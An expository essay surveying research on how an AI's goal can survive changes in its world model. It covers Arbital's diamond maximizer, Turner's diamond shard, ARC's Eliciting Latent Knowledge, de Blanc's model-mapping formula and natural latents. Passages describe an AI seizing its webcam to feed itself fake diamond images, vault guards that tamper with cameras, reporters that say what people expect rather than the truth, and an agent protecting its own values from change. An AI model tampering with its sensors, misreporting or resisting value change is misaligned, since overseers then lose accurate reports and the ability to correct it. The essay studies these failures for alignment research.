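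The full problem still includes difficulties that have little to do with diamond. The AI's computer is part of the physical world, so the AI has to understand that an accident could destroy the computer. Any successor the AI builds must keep the same goal, and the AI may meet other agents that can predict what it will do. Arbital describes a further simplification, the unreflective diamond maximizer. This AI has no rivals and runs on a computer that has unlimited computing power and that nothing in the world can alter. The main remaining difficulty is then probably ontology identification.

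### How the AI loses track of diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two gaps in the designers' knowledge. They may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so not know what a carbon atom really is. Or they may know this but not how the AI's model represents carbon atoms.

The second gap alone defeats AIXI, whose hypotheses can be any computer program. A program that predicts AIXI's webcam images well might contain a model of every atom in the room, but there is no general method for finding the atoms in an arbitrary program. The designers know the meaning of only one part, the predicted images. They could tell AIXI to seek images of diamonds, but then it could take control of its webcam and feed itself pictures of diamonds.

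Arbital's next example is an agent whose hypotheses its designers can read. Suppose the designers know the atomic physics of about 1900 but nothing about nuclei. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its model stores each atom as a record with a number for the element (type 6 is carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 records that list exactly four other type-6 records, and it works for every universe the agent can consider.

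1. The agent begins with a probability for each atomic universe and a fixed rule for working out what its webcam would show in each.
2. As it observes the world, it shifts its confidence towards the universes that predict its observations best, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected count of diamond.
3. It sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, which no straightforward atomic universe predicts.
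4. The simplest hypothesis left is an atomic universe containing an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.
5. The agent now acts to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer.

Nobody knows what it would do at that point. It assigns no value to the real diamonds around it, because in its model they are only data inside a simulation.

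Letting the agent consider other kinds of universe doesn't help. It would then learn nuclear physics correctly, but its new model would contain protons, neutrons and electrons, and none of them has the label "type 6". The utility function would find no diamond in any such universe, whatever the agent did. If p is the small probability that the agent still gives to atomic universes, and its actions don't affect p, then

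expected score of an action = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (expected diamond if the universe is atomic)

The first term is the same for every action, so the choice of action depends only on the second, even if p is one in a billion. This is why Arbital treats an agent that believes only in fundamental carbon atoms as equivalent to one that cares only about them.

A chemist who learned about nuclei would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and keep counting diamonds as before. Armstrong would not say that the chemist's goal had splintered, since it has an obvious natural continuation. Arbital calls carrying a goal over to a new theory in this way "utility rebinding". When the Arbital page was written, its author knew of no candidate formula for doing this, even for a machine with infinite computing power.

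Designers today could write the goal in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known of those for only about a century, and something else may underlie them. A practical AI would probably meet the problem long before it discovered new physics. It would have to think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, without modelling the aeroplane atom by atom. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, that alone could break the link to its goal.

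### Finding the diamonds again

One proposal is to restrict the language in which the AI forms hypotheses. The language should be able to describe almost any world, but in a form that lets designers inspect a hypothesis and find causes and categories. In a Bayesian network, for example, arrows link variables from causes to effects, so "the cause of this picture" has a definite meaning. The hope described on Arbital is that in a rich enough language of this kind, the best hypothesis would already have a category for diamond, because the category helps with prediction. But the simplest network might describe a machine running some other program that simulates the world, and then the designers would again have a program they could not read.

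If the language is readable, designers can describe diamond by its structure and have a program search the model for a match. The program can run again whenever the model changes. Arbital's sample description is of things made of six X's near six Y's and six Z's, each bound by shared X's to four similar things in a tetrahedron. This is very close to Lewis's method, with X, Y and Z as the variables. But the designers have to guess how the AI will represent an atom and choose the right amount of detail. X, Y and Z are presumably electrons, protons and neutrons, so the description, read literally, fits only carbon-12 and leaves out the roughly 1% of natural carbon atoms that have a seventh neutron. A chemist in 1900 couldn't have mentioned these particles and might have described diamond as atoms bound to four others of the same kind, which also fits silicon crystals. Lewis had noticed the same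 trade-off in theories with more or fewer clauses.

Instead of describing diamond, designers could show the AI labelled pictures and tell it that the goal is whatever caused them. But the camera and the lamp also helped to cause the pictures. Arbital mentions another objection, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI that can model distant superintelligences has to consider that one of them may be simulating it. By running many copies of the AI that couldn't tell they were copies, a superintelligence could make anything it liked the most probable cause of the pictures.

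The AI could also ask its programmers whenever it finds several candidates. Arbital presents this as better than pursuing a weighted mixture of them, especially when they call for different strategies. However, the AI must then be able to identify its programmers. If its goal system describes them as beings made of carbon atoms, and it can find only quantum fields, it can't identify either its programmers or diamonds.

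A commenter on Arbital's page thought this problem arises only when designers specify the programmers by hand in a fixed ontology. An AI that had learned what a programmer is from what it saw and heard could use the same method under the new physics. The commenter suspected that the problem was an artefact of the example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world. That is a fair criticism of AIXI-atomic, and nobody trains modern systems by listing type-6 atoms. But an AI that learns a concept from examples may learn the wrong one, as the word classifiers in HappyFaces did, so designers would have to look for the error in the learned concept instead of in a handwritten definition.

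Finally, programmers could inspect the model after each change and mark the diamonds again by hand. According to Arbital, something like this might avoid the problem in practice for a limited AI that carries out orders, if its model changes slowly or most changes leave some levels of it intact. This method would fail once the model changed faster than people could read it.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

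Even a successful rebinding requires decisions about cases the old goal did not cover. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons. However, that definition was written after neutrons were discovered, and a goal written in 1900 would not indicate whether their number matters.

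For diamonds, either answer about carbon-14 would do, since the isotope is extremely rare. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something we should care about a great deal. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees share some of these, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but have smaller frontal cortexes and lack recursive language. We could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about it. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities answers this question, perhaps without having thought about chimpanzees.

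### Rescue or rewind

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y should replace X in the utility function. Its example is people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of them conclude that heat doesn't exist and that the universe is a sadder place than they thought. Arbital recommends that they keep valuing warmth, since they have only learned what it consists of.

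Physics can't show that this reaction is the right one. An agent that no longer values warmth is consistent, and so is one that values the motion of particles, and neither has any reason to become like the other. Arbital's argument is meant for people who haven't yet settled their principles. It appeals to their sense that it would be strange to end up valuing nothing because the universe isn't how they pictured it. Lewis's calm response to Mackie was similar.

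The near-realizer rule gives the same result for heat. The motion of particles melts ice, passes from hot things to cooler ones, and does nearly everything else people believed heat did.

The two approaches give different results when people have built a theory on a mistake. Suppose they believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, which doesn't exist, and decided that this fluid was what they valued. Under the near-realizer rule, "caloric" would refer to whatever comes closest, if it is close enough, and otherwise to nothing. Arbital suggests electricity as a possible candidate but advises against looking for one. People should instead go back to the feelings about warmth they had before they heard of caloric, and find out what in the world those feelings fit. Similarly, someone who believed that goodness is whatever God commands, and who then stops believing in God, should go back to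 the moral feelings behind the theory instead of looking for the most godlike thing available.

Lewis could reach the same result by applying his rule to "heat" and letting "caloric" refer to nothing. But his role contains whatever people believe, however they came to believe it, and a false belief counts against every candidate. Arbital would remove a belief that came from a factual mistake, along with the values that people built on it. This is a useful addition, because it is reasonable to weight a belief by how people came to hold it.

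But it can't be the only basis. Arbital points out that many people came to think everyone should have rights partly because they believed God had created all souls equal. An atheist who went back to the feelings they had before believing in God might also stop thinking that everyone should have rights. Arbital describes several possible policies, from keeping any moral theory that doesn't need an enormous stretch to keeping only the original feelings, and doesn't choose between them.

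An AI may also have no earlier concern to go back to. People had feelings about warmth before they had theories about it, but AIXI-atomic has just a count of type-6 records. Only its designers had the earlier interest in diamonds. To rewind, it would have to know why they chose this count and treat their reasons as more authoritative than the count itself, and its utility function gives it no reason to do this.

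Arbital's default also handles some ties differently from Lewis's rule. If people had always valued the "heat" of chili peppers together with the heat of a fireplace, and then discovered that the two are unrelated, they might decide to value both, or they might reconsider. Under Lewis's rule, the word would refer to nothing if the two fitted it equally well.

### An agent that keeps its own concept of diamond

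Alex Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, argues that a trained agent could keep its goal through changes in its theory of matter without anyone having to define "diamond". Turner aims for an AI that makes a great many diamonds, not necessarily as many as possible. In the story the AI also kills everyone, which Turner allows because the exercise only tests whether designers can choose an AI's goal.

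1. A large network learns from images and other data until it has many concepts, including one for diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom go and get diamonds.
2. The designers reward it for approaching a diamond. They sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, a shiny white object or five chairs, and penalise it for approaching those.
3. The tasks become harder, from simple walks to mazes and games of chess, but each ends near a diamond.

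Turner expects this to produce a "diamond shard", a learned influence on decisions that activates in situations involving diamonds. It would steer the agent towards typical diamonds, using the concept the network already had. Turner thinks the concept would then last for two reasons. During training, decisions based on it keep earning rewards, so newer and stranger concepts have little chance to replace it. Later, when the agent understands its own training, it can predict that losing interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it will avoid any change with this effect.

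The first reason answers the story of AIXI-atomic well. A concept formed from the look and behaviour of diamonds doesn't depend on any theory of atoms, so it can survive the discovery of nuclei, as jewellers' concept of diamonds did. The second reason is partly circular, because an agent that compares the number of diamonds under two models of the world must already be able to find diamonds in both. Turner lists a related open question about what counts as being near a diamond once an agent that has thought of itself as a robot learns that it is running on a server farm.

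The main reply came from a critic who expected training to produce many goals besides the intended one. The agent might want glittering things or stones cut in a certain style, or want to be near diamonds without caring how many there are. Harder tasks would also reinforce goals such as understanding the world. Once the agent began to reflect on itself, it would have to resolve conflicts between these goals, and small details could decide the outcome. The critic compared this to a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but on reflection the person may side with the unease.

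Turner answered that if the diamond shard had the most influence when the agent settled its values, the agent would reject any settlement that led to no diamonds. This answer addresses a settlement that drops diamonds altogether, but it is weaker against one that gradually changes what the agent counts as a diamond, because the agent would judge the result with the altered concept. There is also some support for the critic's first point in Brown and Young's maze agents, which were trained to find a red cross and came to value red things and crosses separately, although Turner's substitute objects are meant to prevent this.

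The critic also objected that an AI which makes some diamonds while pursuing other things doesn't solve the original problem, which researchers had posed to learn how to aim an AI at a definite target. Turner didn't claim to have solved that problem, and considers maximizing a single quantity an unnatural goal for a trained agent.

### The diamond in the vault

Turner's agent needs its concept of diamond only for its own decisions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) also want an AI to answer people's questions in the people's own terms. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor uses the video so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plans whose results look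 good to them.

A plan could look good on video even if a thief had replaced the diamond with a fake or the AI had interfered with the camera. If the predictor predicts a reassuring video because someone has tampered with the camera, its calculations must reflect the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, in which a less capable AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly when people can't tell.

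To show what the reporter should learn, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. The people's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have only a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The reporter can then go through the points, find the diamond and set the people's variable to the right value. But the same labels also fit a reporter that predicts what people would say after seeing the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* notes that such a reporter gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or hackers have only made it look safe.

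Training that favours simple translations may miss the correct one, which can be very long. If the predictor's model describes fields, the translation may have to go from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from molecules to solid objects, with no obvious limit on its complexity. This is a problem for any method that uses simplicity to pick out the natural continuation of a concept, including Armstrong's.

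Christiano and colleagues think a clean change in physics is a useful illustration of the problem but an unlikely form of it. They are more worried about networks whose calculations don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They considered having people adopt the predictor's network as their own, but the best network might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people then couldn't use it to answer their questions.

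### Miasma and strawberries

The report is limited to questions that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. It discusses unclear cases only to explain that limit, but two of them are directly relevant to reference.

In the first, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party in a pattern people attribute to miasma, the AI should say that miasma was present, since something real lies behind the pattern. If someone poisoned the guests one by one, it should say that miasma was not the cause, even though people would have thought it was. This is almost Lewis's rule, because "miasma" refers to whatever does most of what people thought miasma did. It also differs from Arbital's treatment of caloric, though the two systems have different jobs. A system that answers questions has to interpret the words people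 use, while a system with a goal can be guided by what people cared about before they adopted the theory. Christiano and colleagues don't insist on their answer. They think the theory of miasma is too thin to give many questions a definite answer, and that clarifying the right behaviour would be a philosophical problem.

In the second case, an AI has assembled a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result really is a strawberry. The reporter doesn't have to decide that, but it should be able to tell people that the object didn't come from a strawberry plant. If the AI also made the plant, people can ask where the plant came from, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The method adds to the role of "strawberry" a clause about origin, which a list of physical properties would leave out.

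### Would factual labels settle questions of value?

A 2022 response to the report argued that a general method for training such reporters would prove too much. The argument assumes a method that meets two conditions. First, if the training labels are correct, the reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no, although it may answer no when the true answer is yes. Second, the reporter correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the "easy set" from which the labels came.

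The method can then be repeated. Suppose people can judge every plan that uses one of the vault's machines. The method produces a reporter that also correctly approves at least one plan that uses two. Since the reporter's approvals are always right, that plan can join the easy set, and the method can run again. If a suitable predictor is always available, the process continues until the easy set includes every case.

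But some of those cases raise more than factual questions. The response describes a paragliding event whose organisers tracked which pilots had a licence. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably extend their categories in more than one way, and they chose based on what the categories were for. A method that extended every concept correctly to every case would therefore need information about people's purposes and values, but the labels contained only facts, such as whether a diamond was in a room. The response concluded, without a formal proof, that no method could meet both conditions using a limited set of factual labels.

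One reply is that the true concept need not cover every case. If a plan takes the diamond apart into molecules and reassembles it, the reporter can label the case ambiguous. A planner that accepts only a clear yes will then choose another plan, and there are many ordinary ways to keep a diamond safe. The first condition allows for this, since the reporter can withhold approval from a plan without making a forbidden mistake.

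Another commenter thought the argument changed its subject halfway through, from cases with a clear answer to cases in which the meaning of the question is in doubt. The assumption that a suitable predictor can always be found is much stronger when it covers both kinds of case, so surprising consequences are to be expected.

These replies block the conclusion that factual labels would settle every question of value. The formal argument has other gaps. Adding one case at a time may never exhaust an infinite set, and by its own account, the response does not show that the process finishes. A predictor that has learned from recordings of people may also contain a good deal of information about what they care about, beyond what the labels provide.

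Still, the reporter has to flag ambiguous cases, and the response argued that this also requires knowledge of values. One of its defenders imagined robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its mirrored molecules are incompatible with any food on Earth. A reporter that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs might not flag this one as ambiguous. Moving the dog across the room is also a simple geometric change, but it is harmless, as is mirroring a diamond. People could ask whether the dog will be able to eat, but only if they think to.

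The reporter could refuse every case that differs much from its labelled examples, but it would need a standard for "much", and a strict standard would reject many harmless plans. One commenter suggested that some region around the labelled cases must be safe, including at least whatever follows logically from them. That is plausible, but nobody in the exchange could say how far the region extends or how a system would find its boundary.

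### What these proposals contribute to the search

The diamond problem states a role more fully than the image and CoinRun experiments did. Designers can describe how carbon atoms relate to each other and to their parts, and the people's network in the vault example records how the diamond relates to robbers and cameras. A language model can now add much more, including a diamond's hardness, optical properties and uses. One commenter concluded that for an AI with a language model inside it, most of what remains of the problem is getting the AI to pursue the goal.

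Arbital's advice to rewind is a partial rule for weighting the role, since it gives no weight to a belief that came from a factual mistake. None of the proposals has a general way to generate candidates. Arbital's proposal rests on the hope that the AI's model will already contain the right category, Turner expects ordinary training to produce it, and Christiano and colleagues leave the search for a translation to training. The proposals are also vague about how to score candidates. Arbital's search by description accepts or rejects a candidate without measuring how closely it fits, and the labels in the vault example give the same score to any two reporters that agree on the easy cases.

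The usual proposal on Arbital is for the AI to ask its programmers when candidates tie. The reply about ambiguous cases adds something like a threshold, because it lets the AI treat a poor fit as a reason not to pursue a plan. This works well for a goal that the AI can achieve with undisputed examples. With a term like "good", the AI could avoid strange cases this way only if people agreed about enough of the ordinary ones.

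## Mathematical maps from an old world model to a new one

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives a formula for carrying a goal from one model to another when both are small enough to write out in full. The method finds the map between the models that best preserves how their states lead to one another, then uses it to translate the agent's utility function. It returns an answer for almost any pair of models, but the answer may not be good. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that a concept that meets two conditions must have a counterpart in any other model of a certain kind. Their theorem doesn't locate the counterpart in the other model, and it doesn't cover concepts that fail the conditions.

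### Matching states by what they lead to

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to some state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. Two kinds of table describe such a model completely. For each action x, the table Tˣ contains the probability of moving from any state to any other. The table A contains the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has tables T₀ˣ and A₀, plus a utility for every state. The new model has tables T₁ˣ and A₁ but no utilities.

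A state is defined by its place among the other states, not by its name, much as X in the detective's story is defined as whoever did what X did. The actions and sensor readings are the same in both models, so they are like the words in the story that keep their usual meanings, such as "attic".

The method uses two maps. The first, φ, turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, so it runs in the same direction as Armstrong's refinement map. The second, ψ, goes the other way. With a good pair of maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one could translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. This should come close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc therefore chooses the φ and ψ that minimise

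Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here D is the D_KL of the DivDis penalties, added up over all the starting states. The first two terms measure how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the tables the wrong size to multiply. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

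The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Fill φ and ψ with random probabilities.
2. Adjust them a little at a time, keeping any change that lowers the sum, until no small change helps.
3. Repeat from other random starting points, and keep the pair of maps with the lowest sum.
4. Give each new state s the average utility of the old states it maps to, U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U₀(r).

### A corridor with an extra square

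In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has a utility of 1 and the others 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

Step 2 can get stuck, because a pair of maps may be better than all its close neighbours without being the best overall. De Blanc's program found several such pairs. The best result from 10 runs was:

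| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The middle square has no single counterpart, so the map splits it almost evenly between two old squares. This doesn't affect the agent's goal, but it would matter if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four squares. The fourth new square would then have a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

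De Blanc observes that translating a square into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two end squares, but square 2 or 4 of the new model comes back as itself only 71.5% of the time, and the middle square only 27.6%.

### A best map when every map is poor

The sum nearly always has a lowest value, and de Blanc sets no limit on how high that value may be. For example, suppose the old model has two places, left and right, and the agent always ends up in whichever it chooses. Its sensors always give the same reading. The agent then learns that neither action has any effect, and that it ends up in either of two places with equal probability.

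The old model was certain about four results, one for each action in each place, but a simulation of them in the new model can do no better than a probability of one half for each. The lowest possible sum is therefore 4 bits. Several maps reach it, including one that matches left with left, one that swaps the two places and one that blends them equally. If the old goal was to be on the right, the agent might now prefer either place or neither, depending on the map. This does no harm, since the agent can't influence where it goes. But the procedure would return one of these maps just as it returned the map for the corridor, with no sign that the old goal had lost most of its meaning.

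The method has no best map if the new model can produce a sensor reading that had zero probability in every old state, because the second term of the sum is then infinite whatever φ is. This could easily happen, since a reading that was impossible under the old model is a good reason to look for a new one. A programmer could avoid the problem by giving every reading at least a tiny probability.

Symmetry causes a different problem. Suppose an agent wants to be in room A, and can either stay where it is or switch between A and an identical-looking room B. If its new model has the same structure, matching A with A and matching A with B both give a sum of zero. The random starting point then determines which map the program finds, and so which room the agent tries to reach. Blending the two maps equally doesn't help, because that raises the sum to 8 bits. The agent may know which room it is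 in now, which would show which map is correct, but the formula uses only transitions and sensor readings. Smith's permutation problem for colour words also comes from symmetry.

The sum also gives every state equal weight, regardless of how often the agent visits it or how much the agent's goal depends on it. Armstrong's distance between models, L(r), has nearly the opposite fault, because it almost ignores differences in improbable situations, and it doesn't take the goal into account either.

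De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too long on large models. The method doesn't yet cover models whose time steps differ in length, or agents that replace their sensors. De Blanc hopes others will do better, perhaps by finding out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### When a counterpart must exist

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but explain it differently. The data has two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a variable that nobody observes directly. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

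- Mediation: to someone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature is a good example. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas in a container is enough to work out the temperature very precisely. Once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in the other.

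The theorem applies if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's, which we can call M, satisfies at least mediation. The proof is short.

1. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Pick any value of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
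4. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of Λ, which means that Λ is a function of M.

Whatever latent Bob uses contains Alice's concept, though it may also contain much else. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry exactly the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. X₁ itself satisfies mediation, because learning X₁ a second time adds no information. The same is true of X₂, so Bob could use either as his latent. For Alice's guarantee to cover every choice Bob might make, her latent must be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. The converse assumes that her latent satisfies mediation. Without that assumption, a useless constant would also qualify, because it translates into any model.

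The steps above use only redundancy on Alice's side. Mediation makes her latent unique, but a concept that doesn't satisfy it can still have a counterpart in Bob's model.

### Allowing for error

Real concepts rarely meet either condition exactly, so the theorem has a version with errors:

H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

The left side is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, for someone who knows M. The first term on the right is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given M. It is zero if mediation holds exactly. The other two terms measure how much each part fails to reveal about Λ.

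*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves this bound in a few lines of algebra. Someone who knows M may still be uncertain about Λ. Learning X₁ would leave at most H(Λ | X₁) of that uncertainty. The rest is the information X₁ adds about Λ to what M provides. Since X₂ almost determines Λ, X₁ can't add much more information about Λ than about X₂, and the excess is at most H(Λ | X₂).

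### Two runs of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell apply the bound to a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two runs are independent given the bias. Let Λ be the majority result of the first run. The first run determines Λ exactly. The second run nearly always has the same majority, except when the bias is close to one half, so on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ. The bound then implies that the bias also leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ.

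Wentworth and Lorell's general bound is 0.12 bits, because it uses the larger of the two redundancy errors twice. The same calculation for shorter runs shows how quickly the guarantee weakens:

| Tosses in each run | Uncertainty left by the other run (bits) | General bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.84 |

A majority result contains at most 1 bit, so the general bound rules nothing out for runs of five tosses or fewer. The sharper bound, in the middle column, still rules out a little. With one toss in each run, a head in the second run makes a head in the first only two-thirds likely. The sharper bound is then 0.92 bits, while the true uncertainty about a toss of a coin whose bias is known is 0.72 bits.

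The majority is not a natural latent, even for long runs. Knowing that most tosses were heads only places the bias between one half and 1, and each run contains much more information about the other. Two runs of 1,000 tosses share about 3.9 bits, and the majority accounts for less than one of them. A better candidate is the bias, rounded to what *Approximately deterministic natural latents* calls "reasonable precision". If Alice rounds too coarsely, her latent doesn't explain all of the connection between the runs, and if she rounds too finely, she can't work out the rounded bias from one run.

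More tosses don't remove this difficulty completely. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that someone who has seen one of two long runs can always gain about half a bit of information about the exact bias by seeing the other. Doubling the number of tosses halves the variance of the best estimate, which adds about half a bit of information regardless of the starting number. This half-bit loss matters less in longer runs because they share more information in total.

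### Natural latents and splintering

HappyFaces, a set of images with words written across faces, illustrates what this guarantee covers. Let X₁ be the face and X₂ the word. In the labelled images, either one determines the label. If the label also accounts for everything the face and the word have in common, it is an exact natural latent. Any agent that predicts these images correctly, with a latent that satisfies mediation, must then have the label somewhere in its model. But the theorem doesn't determine whether the label stands for happiness or for a printed word, because the two are the same variable on these images.

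Once 10% of the images contain a conflict, no such variable exists. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) works through an equivalent case, a random bit and a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The two share 0.53 bits of information, but only a constant can be determined with certainty from each one alone. The simplest variable that fully explains the connection contains 0.87 bits, more than the two share, and can't be recovered from either one alone. Even if a random bit replaces an otherwise perfect copy in just 1% of cases, there is no exact natural latent, although the two still share over 0.95 bits.

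An exact natural latent is therefore something like a bundle of features that has not yet splintered. Two agents can be sure that they have the same concept while these features occur together, but the theorem does not determine which features to follow once they separate.

### How closely the agents' predictions must match

De Blanc does not assume that the two models' predictions agree, since the sum measures how far they disagree. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂ but may disagree about everything else.

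*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) had already shown that two agents can nearly agree in their predictions and still have very different natural latents. In its example, the data is a million random bits sent down a cable and the million bits that come out. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, so the output equals the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By the usual measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is small for two million bits of data. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty. Both latents meet the conditions with errors of only around a billionth of a bit.

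Some readers thought this was as it should be, because Alice and Bob believe they live in different worlds, and a sensible agent would keep both hypotheses about the cable, with separate concepts for each. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way to construct the latents that keeps them close when the predictions are close, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

An AI will usually change its theory of matter because the old one made a wrong prediction. The requirement then limits the theorem to cases where both theories make the same predictions, such as the behaviour of gases at room temperature. De Blanc's method can at least be tried where the predictions differ.

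Redundancy also limits the guarantee to concepts that Alice could have read off the data. When her concept meets the condition, she can easily translate it by having Bob's model generate a typical X₁ from his latent, then applying f₁ to the result. The diamond in the vault is not like this, because the video looks the same when someone has tampered with the camera. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* made a similar point, that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

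Alice could let X₁ and X₂ be the positions of atoms in two parts of the vault instead of camera images. That would probably work for diamond, since any small piece of a crystal reveals its structure. But then both agents would have to make predictions about atoms, and an agent with a new theory of matter might not have atoms in its model.

### Extensions from 2026

Some latents, such as the exact bias of a coin, contain randomness that the data can't fully reveal. Neither run of flips determines the bias, although each adds only a little to what the other reveals. Wentworth and Lorell call this kind of latent stochastic. They call a latent deterministic if each part of the data determines it. Deterministic latents give the cleaner guarantee, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that a good stochastic natural latent always implies a good deterministic one. They published a proof in 2025,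 but *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours of working through it.

Lorell (2026) proved the result in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* after about a month of work with language models, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. The total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Readers soon reduced this constant to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95.

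Even a factor of 96 is too large to be useful for the coin. As a stochastic latent, the bias has a total error of about 1 bit, half a bit for each run, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. But a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits, all of it from failing to explain the information that two runs of 1,000 tosses share.

A natural latent is also a single variable that can be inferred from any part of the data, whereas ordinary concepts overlap and form hierarchies. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate latent for every group of observations. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) illustrates the theory with 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. Some latents record the centre of a single cluster, others record the centre of a larger group, and one records the shape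 that all the clusters share. A model scores well if, for every set of points, the latents that affect those points contain little more information than the points themselves.

If two models both have perfect scores, their concepts match, provided that each latent is taken together with the broader ones above it. The agreement between natural latents is a special case. The theory therefore covers many more concepts, though it keeps the most demanding condition. A perfect score requires that any single point be enough to work out every latent above it, but one point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre.

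### Trained networks and human values

Wentworth and Lorell give several reasons to expect different minds to share concepts. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what it might refer to. Researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge parts of different networks into one that works. These observations suggest that concepts often converge, but they don't show that the shared concepts are natural latents. Today's networks learn mostly from pictures and text that people made, which could explain much of the similarity.

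None of this work tests the two conditions on a trained network. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* proposes a test based on the prediction that, as two views of a scene overlap less, shared concepts should lose whole features one at a time instead of gradually blurring. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of its authors warned that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to large language models is probably deeply confused. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) hopes to eventually look through an AI's concepts for a good goal and point the AI at it. Researchers would then need to know how networks represent the structure of their surroundings, which he describes as a wide open question.

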